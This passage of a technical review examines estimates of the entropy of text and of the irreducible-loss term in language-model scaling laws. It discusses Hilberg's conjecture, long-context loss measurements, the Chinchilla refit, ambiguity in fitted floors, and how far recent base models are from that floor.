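| 31 | 0.914 | 1.092 |
| 127 | 0.751 | 0.897 |
| 255 | 0.724 | 0.862 |
| 511 | 0.709 | 0.842 |

On the book, increasing the context from 127 to 255 tokens lowered the loss by 0.036 bits per character, and increasing it to 511 lowered it by another 0.020. If the reductions kept shrinking at this rate, the loss would level off at about 0.82 bits per character. But two steps are too few to establish a trend, and different formulas can fit the same short range of contexts while predicting very different limits.

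Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's figures are consistent with a limit of zero. According to Scheibner and colleagues, he proposed that the entropy of the next character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. Four times as much context would then halve the entropy. The total information in a text would grow in proportion to the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long as another would contain only 10 times as much information.

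A limit of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with text that keeps reporting new facts. The earlier pages of a sports almanac don't fully determine next season's scores. If such facts added information at a steady rate, even one bit per page, entropy per character could become very small but could not fall to zero.

The measured losses also fall much more slowly than Hilberg's formula predicts. Under the formula, doubling the context lowers the entropy by 29 percent, but going from 255 to 511 tokens lowered LLaMA-7B's loss on the book by only 2 percent. Starting from Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits at 100 characters, the formula gives 0.06 to 0.13 bits at 10,000, far below the loss of any model discussed here. These losses can't refute the conjecture, because they are only upper bounds on the entropy and a model may fail to use distant context.

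### Losses over ten thousand characters

Scheibner and colleagues measured how loss changes over much longer contexts, using four models. Three of them, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 1B, were trained on between 4 and 36 trillion tokens. The researchers trained the fourth themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and less than a hundredth as much data. They ran each model on 30,000 strings from C4, a public collection of web pages, and calculated the average loss at every position up to 4,096 tokens, or up to 2,048 for their own model, which could take no more.

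Beyond about 1,000 characters of context, the three released models had almost the same loss. It was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The fourth model's loss was higher and fell a little more slowly, but followed the same pattern. The decline is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one model. The models differed more with under 100 characters of context, which surprised the researchers because spelling and grammar should matter most there.

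As the context grew, OLMo 2's loss fell because it predicted a larger share of tokens with near certainty and the rest with slightly less uncertainty. Each change accounted for about half of the decline in average uncertainty.

During the fourth model's training, the loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. The loss of a model with too little training could therefore level off as the context gets longer, even if more distant text still contained useful information.

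The results also depended on the kind of text. OLMo 2's loss kept falling beyond 1,000 characters on web pages and Wikipedia, but appeared to level off on poems from Project Gutenberg. There is less evidence for poetry, with 6,220 strings compared to 61,280 for web pages in the same test. Each poetry string also stops at 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. It could contain several short poems, and one poem may not help much in predicting the next.

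Scheibner and colleagues looked for long-range structure without relying on a model by calculating the mutual information between characters at different distances. This is the number of bits by which knowing one character reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. It fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters but remained above zero for thousands. On web pages, it fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.12, so increasing the distance tenfold lowered it by only about 24 percent. On Wikipedia, it was smaller and seemed to drop faster beyond 1,000 characters, where the loss also fell more slowly than on web pages.

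These correlations do not by themselves show that distant text helps with prediction. If each paragraph depends only on the one before, the first and tenth can still be correlated, but a reader who has just seen the ninth learns nothing more about the tenth from the first. The falling loss is better evidence that distant text directly influences the next character. If that influence ended at some distance, the floor would stop falling once the context reached that distance.

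### Other explanations for the decline

Scheibner and colleagues also consider an explanation in which no word depends directly on distant words. A page usually has some features that stay the same throughout, such as its subject and style. The more of the page a model has read, the more precisely it can infer these features, and the better it can predict the next word. Such features would also produce correlations at long distances. If some pages used only capital letters, for example, any two characters on the same page would be correlated, however far apart.

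Under this explanation, the loss should level off once the model has inferred these features precisely. The researchers saw no plateau on some collections, so they conclude that the uncertainty remaining after that would have to be less than half a bit per character, or 3 bits per word at six characters per word. They also mention models that give text a nested structure, as in grammar, but these too involve direct connections over long distances.

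The loss on web pages may also have fallen because of how the researchers sampled them. Each string began within 100 characters of the start of its text, so more context always meant a later position on the page. Long web pages may end with comments, lists or repeated notices that are easy to predict, which would lower the loss even if the extra context were useless. The loss also kept falling on Wikipedia, where this objection is weaker because the researchers cut long articles into several strings.

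Memorisation is harder to rule out. C4 is a public collection, and the researchers describe their own model's training data as a filtered part of it. A model trained on a page may need to read some of it before it can recall the rest. Its loss would then fall along the page, and the share of nearly certain tokens would grow. The dated BBC articles could exclude this for models that finished training before the articles were published. Scheibner and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across their collections, but they followed the BBC articles for at most 2,000 tokens. Memorisation cannot explain the mutual information, because they counted it directly from the text.

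### A theory with a constant rate

Zhong and colleagues propose a theory in which entropy per token settles at a value above zero. It assumes that people understand a text as nested chunks of meaning. A story consists of episodes, which consist of smaller scenes, and so on down to phrases and single words. In the model, a random procedure divides a text into at most K chunks, with every combination of sizes equally likely, including sizes of zero. It then divides each chunk in the same way, and stops at single tokens or when a division leaves a chunk whole.

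For a text of three tokens and K = 2, the sizes can be 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3, each with a probability of one quarter. If there is a chunk of two tokens, it can then split into 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, each with a probability of one third. This gives eight possible trees, two with a probability of 1/4 and six with a probability of 1/12. Their entropy is:

½ ln 4 + ½ ln 12 = 1.94 nats

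That is 0.65 nats per token. As texts get longer, the entropy per token approaches a constant that depends only on K, about 1.1 nats for K = 2 and 2.5 nats for K = 4. The theory therefore gives a higher rate for kinds of text that split into more chunks, rather than a single rate for English. Zhong and colleagues suggest that K may reflect how many chunks readers have to keep in mind at once, which would fit the low values they found for children's stories and the high value for poetry.

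For the Reddit stories, K = 4 fit best, which gives a rate of 2.5 nats per token, or about 1 bit per character. Zhong and colleagues chose K by comparing chunk sizes, without using any measured loss, so the rate could have been far from Llama-3.3-70B's loss of 2.56 nats. The fit was worse for the other collections, whose texts are much shorter, but simulated random trees of the same lengths deviated from the theory by about as much.

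The close agreement is also a problem for the theory. A tree records only the sizes of the chunks, so many different stories can have the same tree. If a text always produces the same tree, its entropy equals the entropy of the tree plus the uncertainty that remains once the tree is known. With 2.5 nats per token for the tree and at most 2.56 for the text, at most 0.06 nats per token would be left for the subject, the names and the choice of words. For a story of 1,000 tokens, that is 60 nats, or about 87 bits, roughly the information in eight words taken out of context. It is much more likely that real trees have a lower entropy than the theory assigns to them.

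Matching the chunk sizes at each level doesn't rule this out, because the divisions in a real text may depend on one another in ways the random procedure leaves out. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy can be sensitive to how the smallest chunks split. They present the agreement as evidence that nested structure accounts for a large part of the entropy of text, but they don't claim it accounts for all of it.

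The theory also can't show that Hilberg was wrong, because it gets a constant rate by assuming that chunks of every size split at random in the same way. If later chapters were increasingly predictable from earlier ones, the splits would become less random as the text went on. The stories in the first version of the study ranged from about 100 to 2,500 tokens, and their total surprise grew roughly in proportion to their length. A decline as slow as the one Scheibner and colleagues measured would be hard to see over that range. Whole novels would be a stronger test if they were not in the models' training data and the models could use all of the preceding chapters.

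## What does the irreducible-loss term in a scaling law measure?

Researchers can estimate how far the entropy floor lies below a measured loss by training models of many sizes and tracking how the loss falls as the models grow. If the improvements shrink in a regular way, researchers can extend the curve to a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text and see what loss remains. They call the fitted formula a scaling law and the remaining loss its irreducible-loss term, E. Some of the best-known papers on scaling laws identify E with the entropy of text, which is correct only under assumptions that researchers cannot check from the fit alone.

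### The formula and how researchers fit it

The most popular formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other five quantities.

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size. Even with perfect training, a model with N parameters cannot represent every pattern that helps predict text. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters lowers this term by 21 percent. The term B/D^β is the loss due to limited training, since training uses only D tokens and updates the parameters a limited number of times. With β = 0.28, doubling the data lowers this term by 18 percent. Both terms approach zero as N and D grow without limit, so the loss approaches E.

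Hoffmann and colleagues motivate the formula by comparing three predictors. Let f* be the best of all possible predictors, f_N the best transformer with N parameters (the transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models), and f_ND the model that training actually produces. Then:

L(f_ND) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)]

This equation always holds because the added terms cancel, but it does not specify how the two brackets depend on N and D. L(f*) is the entropy floor for contexts up to the model's maximum context length. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the first bracket depends only on N and the second only on D, and that each shrinks to zero as a power of its variable. If either assumption is wrong, the fitted E need not equal L(f*).

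"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits the five constants in its formula to the measured losses of more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The fit compares logarithms of the losses, so a 1 percent error counts equally at high and low losses. It also gives large errors less weight than a least-squares fit would, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate. The search started from 4,500 combinations of values and improved each one step by step. The best result was E = 1.69 nats per token, with A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

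### From no constant to 1.69 nats

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) proposed scaling laws with no constant term. In its law for model size N, the loss is (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and the predicted loss approaches zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, but wrote that the trend must eventually end because language has non-zero entropy.

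Kaplan and colleagues guessed where this trend might end from a conflict between two of their laws. The first gives the loss for a given amount of compute, the total arithmetic done in training, when developers divide it optimally between model size and data. This loss falls as the 0.050 power of compute. The second gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text, which falls as the 0.095 power of the number of tokens. They thought developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, so the number of tokens would grow only as the 0.26 power of compute. The lowest loss achievable with that text would then fall as the 0.095 × 0.26 ≈ 0.025 power of compute, half as fast as the compute law predicts. At some point, the compute law must therefore predict a loss lower than the text allows.

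Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their compute and data laws begin to conflict at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, for a model with about a trillion parameters. They conjectured that such a model would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of its entropy per token. They called these numbers highly uncertain, and solving the two equations with the rounded constants in their paper gives 1.5 nats instead, at ten times as much compute. The conflict depends on data growing much more slowly than compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, so that the number of tokens rises as the square root of compute. The lowest loss the data allows would then fall in proportion to compute to the power −0.048, almost as fast as the compute law predicts, and most of the conflict would disappear.

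In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added a constant to the power law and fitted it to the losses of models trained on images, videos and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. They noted that this assumes an infinitely large transformer trained on unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

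The clearest case was a set of photographs reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The models predicted each photograph as a sequence of 192 numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The fitted irreducible loss was 3.12 nats per number, or about 600 nats per photograph. According to the same fit, the loss of a model with a billion parameters was only about 4 nats per photograph higher.

One can check this interpretation by extending the curve to infinite model size and, separately, to infinite compute. The data have only one entropy, so both extrapolations should give the same constant. They gave 3.12 and 3.13 for the small photographs, but 0.28 and 0.14 for the mathematics problems. Henighan and colleagues thought that a training setting called weight decay might have distorted the compute curve for the mathematics problems. They fitted no constant for language, because even the largest language models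 did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of its entropy.

Hoffmann and colleagues went further, estimating E at 1.69 nats for text and writing that it should correspond to the text's entropy. The figure almost matches the earlier guess of 1.7, but this is weak support because that guess was so uncertain and concerned a different collection of text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so c would not be an estimate for English, and the company gave no value for it.

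### Redoing the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit that produced the 1.69. They recovered the data for 245 training runs from a chart that shows each run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They left out five runs with unusually high losses, all large models trained on very little data.

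They found two problems with the original constants. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on a number in the billions, this raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The more serious problem was that the errors had been averaged over all runs instead of added up. This made the quantity being minimised so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed this mistake.

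There had been signs that something was wrong. The confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods supported about 20, the ratio they chose for Chinchilla. The new fit also gives about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it:

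L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 482.01/5,915 = 0.081 nats. D is 1.4 × 10¹² and D^0.3658 is about 27,700, so the data term is 2085.43/27,700 = 0.075 nats. The table compares these results with those from the original constants, both as published and before rounding.

| Nats per token | Published constants | Before rounding | New fit |
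|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss (size + data) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The new fit raises the irreducible term E by 0.127 nats per token and lowers the data term by 0.088, while the size term hardly changes. The reducible loss therefore falls from about 0.25 to 0.16, so Chinchilla appears to be more than a third closer to the floor, though the model is the same. The predicted total loss differs by only 2 percent.

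Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That error is small compared with E but is about a fifth of the estimated reducible loss. It is calculated as if the formula were correct, and it covers only chance variation among the runs. The colour scale in the chart starts at 2 nats, so every loss they used was higher than either estimate of E.

### Curves that agree on the data but not on the floor

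Because no model in the fit comes near the floor, the estimate of E depends on how the curve bends at higher losses. A simplified example with compute as the only variable shows how weakly the data may constrain that estimate. Suppose curve A has a floor of 1.80 nats and starts 1.20 above it, and this gap shrinks by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. That is roughly the rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' law for the best use of compute. Curve B has a floor of 1.60 and starts 1.39 above it, and its gap shrinks by 24.3 percent with each tenfold increase.

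| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited | 1.80 | 1.60 |

If the largest run uses 1,000 units of compute, the curves differ by only about 0.01 nats at every measured point, which is as small as the error in reading losses from the Chinchilla chart. Yet the reducible loss of the largest model is 0.41 nats on curve A and 0.60 on curve B. Curve B has a lower floor but declines towards it more slowly, so the two curves look almost the same over the measured range.

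The difference between the curves becomes very large when we compare the compute needed for a given loss. Reaching 1.90 nats would take about 9.3 million units of compute on curve A and 320,000 on curve B, a ratio of 29. Reaching 1.75 nats would take about 100 million units on curve B and would be impossible on curve A.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and runs for Meta's Llama 3. They first fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the standard method. Then, among other constants that matched the data at least as well, they selected those that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the compute of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the set with the least disagreement and 146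 in the set with the most.

Some of this spread comes from an imperfect search for the best fit, since more alternatives can match a poor fit than a good one. The standard method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible. But better searching does not always remove the spread. Mlodozeniec and Frei created an artificial data set for which they could prove how close each fit was to the best one, and two fits within 1 percent of the lowest possible error still implied a 75-fold difference in compute. For the real data, the true range could be wider than they found, because their search may have missed more extreme fits.

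In another artificial example, they mapped all the combinations of E, A and α that fitted the data to within a generous tolerance. The combinations formed a long, curved band, so a change in one constant could offset a change in another, as with curves A and B. A program that reports only the best fit returns one point in this band and doesn't show how long the band is.

### Accurate forecasts with an uncertain floor

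Developers have nevertheless forecast loss very accurately. One example is Delphi, a series of language models by Marin, an open project that publishes its models, data and training methods. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team registered a forecast in advance for its largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used only models trained with at most about 1/300 of that model's compute, and it was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts for all seven larger runs had an average error of 0.018 nats, which would be 0.7 percent of a loss of 2.5 nats.

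Such a forecast predicts the total loss, which is the floor plus the reducible loss, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. For Chinchilla, the published constants and the new fit differ by 0.127 nats on E but by only 0.037 nats on the total. Either may be good enough for a developer who wants to know a planned model's final loss, but they give very different estimates of its distance from the floor.

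Developers can plan a training run without estimating E. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* examines a popular method in which developers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take the size at its lowest point as the best. They repeat this for several amounts of compute to see how the best size grows with compute. The method does not recover the full relation between size, data and loss, so it does not provide an estimate of E.

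A successful forecast narrows the range of possible floors. At 300 times the compute of the largest measured run in the example above, curve A gives a loss of 1.97 nats and curve B gives 1.90. A measurement accurate to 0.2 percent would rule out at least one of them. But two new curves could then agree over the longer range and still have different floors, though closer together than 1.80 and 1.60.

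Delphi's predictability also comes partly from its fixed recipe, which sets the model size, learning rate and other training choices for each amount of compute, so the large runs continue the pattern of the small ones. A recipe that added 0.05 nats of avoidable loss at every scale would be just as predictable, but its curve would level off 0.05 nats above the entropy floor.

The formula behind the 1.69 did much worse on the same models. *Meta Models* fitted it to 81 smaller Delphi runs and used it to predict the seven larger ones. The average error was 0.149 nats, eight times that of the team's own forecast and almost as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss in the new fit. *Meta Models* then used TabPFN, a general-purpose program for making predictions from small tables, to estimate the formula's errors from each run's settings. This correction reduced the average error to 0.009 nats.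 TabPFN had seen only the smaller runs, so such a large improvement means that the formula's errors followed a pattern.

### What E can contain besides entropy

Even a precise value of E could differ from the entropy of text for several reasons, the simplest of which is context length. Hoffmann and colleagues define their ideal predictor as seeing no more tokens than the model can read. Kaplan and colleagues used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and Delphi uses 4,096. Longer contexts lower the loss, as the tests of LLaMA-7B showed, so a law fitted to models with short contexts should have a higher E. This E may still be a true entropy, but only for that context length.

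The tokenizer also matters, because a longer token usually carries more information. If tokens average 4.3 characters, as they did on Kaplan and colleagues' web text, the original fit's 1.69 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character and the new fit's 1.82 is 0.61. With 3.9 characters per token, 1.69 nats would be 0.63 bits per character, so the choice of tokenizer matters as much as the choice of fit. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their own laws depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. About 4 percent of the text behind the 1.69 was computer code, so the figure is not for English prose alone.

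E can also include a penalty for training on one kind of text and testing on another. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) therefore labels E with both the training text and the test text, and defines it as the lowest loss on the test text for a model trained on that training text. In the earlier weather example, suppose the predictor that overrated "windy" had learned its probabilities perfectly from the bulletins of a windier region. Its loss on the original bulletins would stay at 1.75 bits however many of the windier region's bulletins it read, so a scaling law would give E = 1.75, although the entropy is 1.5. The Delphi losses in *Meta Models* may include such a penalty, because the models were trained on web pages, code and mathematical writing but tested on a separate collection called Paloma.

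Limits of the architecture can have the same effect. The ideal predictor in Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation is the best possible predictor, but they trained only transformers, all in a similar way. If such models miss some pattern at every size, E includes the resulting loss. Henighan and colleagues had to assume that no such pattern exists.

Training choices matter most for E when their effect changes with scale, because this changes the shape of the curve. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, following a schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was clearly worse when this schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, which, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, made models trained on less data look worse than they should. In a law fitted to such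 losses, this mistake would distort the constants, including E.

The formula itself is another source of error. It cannot be right at the extremes, since it gives an infinite loss for an untrained model, whereas a model that gave 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. It also seems to be inaccurate within the range that researchers use. When Hoffmann and colleagues divided their best runs into three groups by compute, each group showed a somewhat different trend, and they left this discrepancy for future work. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact instead of simply adding together. On 112 high-compute runs left out of the fit, its average error was 0.6 percent, about a quarter of the error from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

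*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows how much the choice of formula can change the estimated floor. The researchers trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave an irreducible loss, E, of 0.22 nats per token. Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, gave zero. It also fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 percent compared with 1.03. The entropy of code is unlikely to be zero, because programmers choose names and write comments in ways that the preceding code does not determine, although the researchers suggest that there may be no limit to what scaling can achieve. The formulas also differ for models of ordinary size. For a model with 10 billion parameters and unlimited data, Farseer predicts a loss of 0.14 nats per token, which is below the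 other formula's floor.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the resources needed for training. The researchers had similar trouble getting plausible values for the irreducible loss and left it out of their main analysis. When they included it as a check, they estimated it at zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching up to 0.25.

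A fit can also require a constant when the true floor is known to be zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that learn to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough network could reconstruct this activity perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible term, but the fit was much worse without one. They suspect that some of the activity has very little structure, so the error on it falls extremely slowly as networks grow. In a test on random noise, the error fell by only about 9 percent for each tenfold increase in network size (an exponent of −0.04). Over the range of sizes in a typical experiment, such a slow decline is hard to tell from a constant.

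The same could happen with text. Suppose some of the loss comes from facts that each appear in only a few documents. If models learn these facts much more slowly than grammar or common knowledge, a fit over a limited range would count much of this loss as irreducible, even though a large enough model could remove it. E would then be too high, and current models would appear closer to the floor than they are.

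These errors can make E too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of text. A measured loss on new text is a more reliable upper bound, since it can fall below the entropy only by chance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the two by fitting a floor that cannot exceed the lowest loss any of their models achieved on the same text. This rules out some values that are too high, but none that are too low.

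### What theories of scaling assume about E

Some recent theories derive the shape of scaling laws mathematically instead of choosing a formula that fits, so they might also explain what the constant means. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss at each context length approaches the floor for that length. They split the loss into the loss without context and the improvement from each additional token of context. The loss without context nears its minimum early in training, so they treat it as already at that minimum and study how models learn to use context.

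*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives how quickly the average KL divergence shrinks as models and data grow, and equates the irreducible term with the entropy. In its formula, the reducible loss depends on the larger of the model-size and data terms instead of their sum, so enlarging the model alone eventually stops helping. With the constants of the new Chinchilla fit, the larger term is 0.081 nats and the sum is 0.157 nats. Fitting this formula to the same runs would give different constants, probably including a different E.

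Both theories describe models that approach the true distribution as they grow, so the loss that remains is the entropy by construction. If real models behaved this way, E would measure the entropy of text, but we cannot tell whether they do from a fit to models well above that floor.

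## How far above the floor are current models?

For the best open model tested on recent web text, about 5 percent of the loss appears to be reducible. The floor is so uncertain that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 percent. These figures follow from the losses and floor assumptions that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published in their study of how much of a model's ignorance shows up as disagreement between similar models. All the models are base models, trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions.

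### Two models with 512 bytes of context

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that process text one byte at a time, with at most 512 bytes (about 85 words) of context. They estimated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for this setting by giving much larger public models the same limited context and extrapolating from their losses. They also list the losses of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which its developer describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) as the strongest base model it had built.

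| Model | Loss (bits per byte) | Reducible loss (bits per byte) | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.638 | 0.044 | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.682 | 0.089 | 13.0% |

The researchers also tried using Kimi's own loss as the floor, which puts Kimi at the floor and halves DeepSeek's distance to 0.044 bits. They tried no floor below 0.593, so their range includes smaller distances than the table shows but no larger ones.

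### Recent web text

The second set of floors has a range that extends in both directions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took 96 passages of English prose from the August 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They chose pages that mention a date between June and August so that the models were less likely to have trained on them. Each passage was at most 1,024 tokens long, and the first 64 tokens served only as context.

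Their best estimate of the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats (0.375 to 0.481 bits). The table gives the reducible loss of seven open models with the floor set at the bottom of this range, at the best estimate and at the top. The brackets show reducible loss as a share of total loss.

| Model | Loss (bits per byte) | Floor at 0.375 | Floor at 0.458 | Floor at 0.481 |
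|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.481 | 0.106 (22%) | 0.024 (5%) | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.491 | 0.115 (24%) | 0.033 (7%) | 0.009 (2%) |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.509 | 0.133 (26%) | 0.051 (10%) | 0.027 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.527 | 0.152 (29%) | 0.070 (13%) | 0.046 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.539 | 0.164 (30%) | 0.081 (15%) | 0.058 (11%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.555 | 0.180 (32%) | 0.097 (18%) | 0.074 (13%) |
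| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 0.195 (34%) | 0.112 (20%) | 0.089 (16%) |

Uncertainty about the floor matters most for the best models. Moving from the best estimate to the lowest floor multiplies DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's distance above the floor by 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B's by 1.7. The differences between models are the same for every floor. Qwen2.5-72B's loss is 0.089 bits higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's, so at least that much of it must be reducible.

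At 4.8 bytes per token, the average for Qwen's tokenizer on these passages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a perplexity of 5.0, which is equivalent to a choice among 5.0 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 4.6 if the floor is at the best estimate, and 3.5 if it is at the bottom of the range.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base did better than Kimi here but worse with 512 bytes of context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Newer models are not always closer to the floor. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has a higher loss than V3-Base, although the two share their early training.

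The researchers also tested five of the seven models on C4, whose pages date from 2019, and estimated its floor at 0.556 bits per byte. GLM-4.5-Base, the best of the five, was 0.047 bits above it, close to the 0.051 on recent text. All five had higher losses on C4 than on the recent text, although C4's pages are more likely to have been in their training data. The recent pages are apparently easier to predict, perhaps partly because language models helped write some of them.

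### What sets the two ends of the range

The top of the range, 0.481 bits, is DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's own loss, which, like any model's loss, is an upper bound on the floor. The last column of the table shows zero because the researchers set the limit at this loss, so the zero isn't evidence that the model predicts perfectly.

Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that the distance to the floor is zero. They took three 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models that differ only in their random training seed, and combined their predictions by averaging their log probabilities. The three models had an average loss of 0.644 bits per byte, and the combined prediction had a loss of 0.628. At least 0.016 bits per byte of the models' average loss was therefore reducible, whatever the floor is.

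The gain from combining many separately trained copies of a model shrinks slowly as models grow. If the trend for Delphi continued to the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, combining copies would still lower its loss by about 0.008 bits per byte counting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters, or 0.016 counting only the 49 billion active for any one token. Either figure would put the floor below the top of the range, though the extrapolation goes far beyond the models tested.

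The bottom of the range comes from a fit to 28 groups of smaller models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed all the groups share one floor and that their losses approach it as a sum of two power laws in model size. They then tried many values for the floor, refitting part of the formula each time, and kept those whose squared error was at most about 26 percent above the minimum. The lowest value they kept was 0.375 bits.

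The highest floor the fit alone allowed was 0.508 bits, above the measured losses of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base. A floor can't be higher than a loss a model has already reached, so the researchers added the upper limit. They call the result a sensitivity range because the statistical assumptions behind a true confidence interval may not hold. A different formula could also move the lower end, since curves that agree over the measured range can level off at very different values.

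The formula also has no separate term for training data. The Pythia models in the fit all trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimated floor could include some loss caused by limited data. That would make the estimate too high and the models appear closer to the floor than they are.

The procedure is circular, because it measures language models against a floor inferred from the losses of language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base even sets the upper limit on the floor it is measured against. As with E, the estimated floor includes the loss from any pattern that such models miss at every size. The distances in the table are therefore distances from the loss that models of this kind seem to be approaching, and the true floor could be lower.

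### Using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured distance without estimating a floor. They treated a strong model's predictions as the true distribution and calculated the KL divergence of smaller models from it. For example, they used Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for smaller Qwen models and a 25-billion-parameter Delphi model as the reference for smaller Delphi models. If the reference were perfect, the average divergence would equal the reducible loss.

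This method gives a distance for each context separately, because the reference supplies a probability for every possible next word. A single observed word is only weak evidence of the true probabilities in its context. The researchers could therefore check whether a model's uncertainty was high in the same contexts as its estimated reducible loss.

The method cannot detect mistakes that both models make. If the reference and the smaller model both ignored the air pressure in the weather example, the divergence between them would be zero, although each would be one bit above the floor. Shared mistakes are especially likely when both models come from the same family and learned from similar data. The method can also penalise a model for being right where the reference is wrong.

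In the earlier table, Qwen2.5-72B's loss on the recent text is at least 0.089 bits per byte above the floor, so a model that matched Qwen exactly would have an estimated distance of zero but a true distance of at least 0.089. The method is least useful for the strongest models because it needs an even better model as the reference. The researchers left out the largest model from DataDecide, another family in the study, because it came too close to its reference, OLMo-7B, for them to be confident that the reference was better.

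### Calibrated models can be far from the floor

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how well calibrated 45 public models are by trying to correct their predictions. The simplest correction makes every prediction sharper or flatter by the same amount. Others adjust the probability of the top guess, rescale each token separately, or pass the whole list of probabilities through a small neural network. Each correction could use only the model's probabilities, not the preceding text. They fitted each correction on some passages and measured how much it lowered the loss on others.

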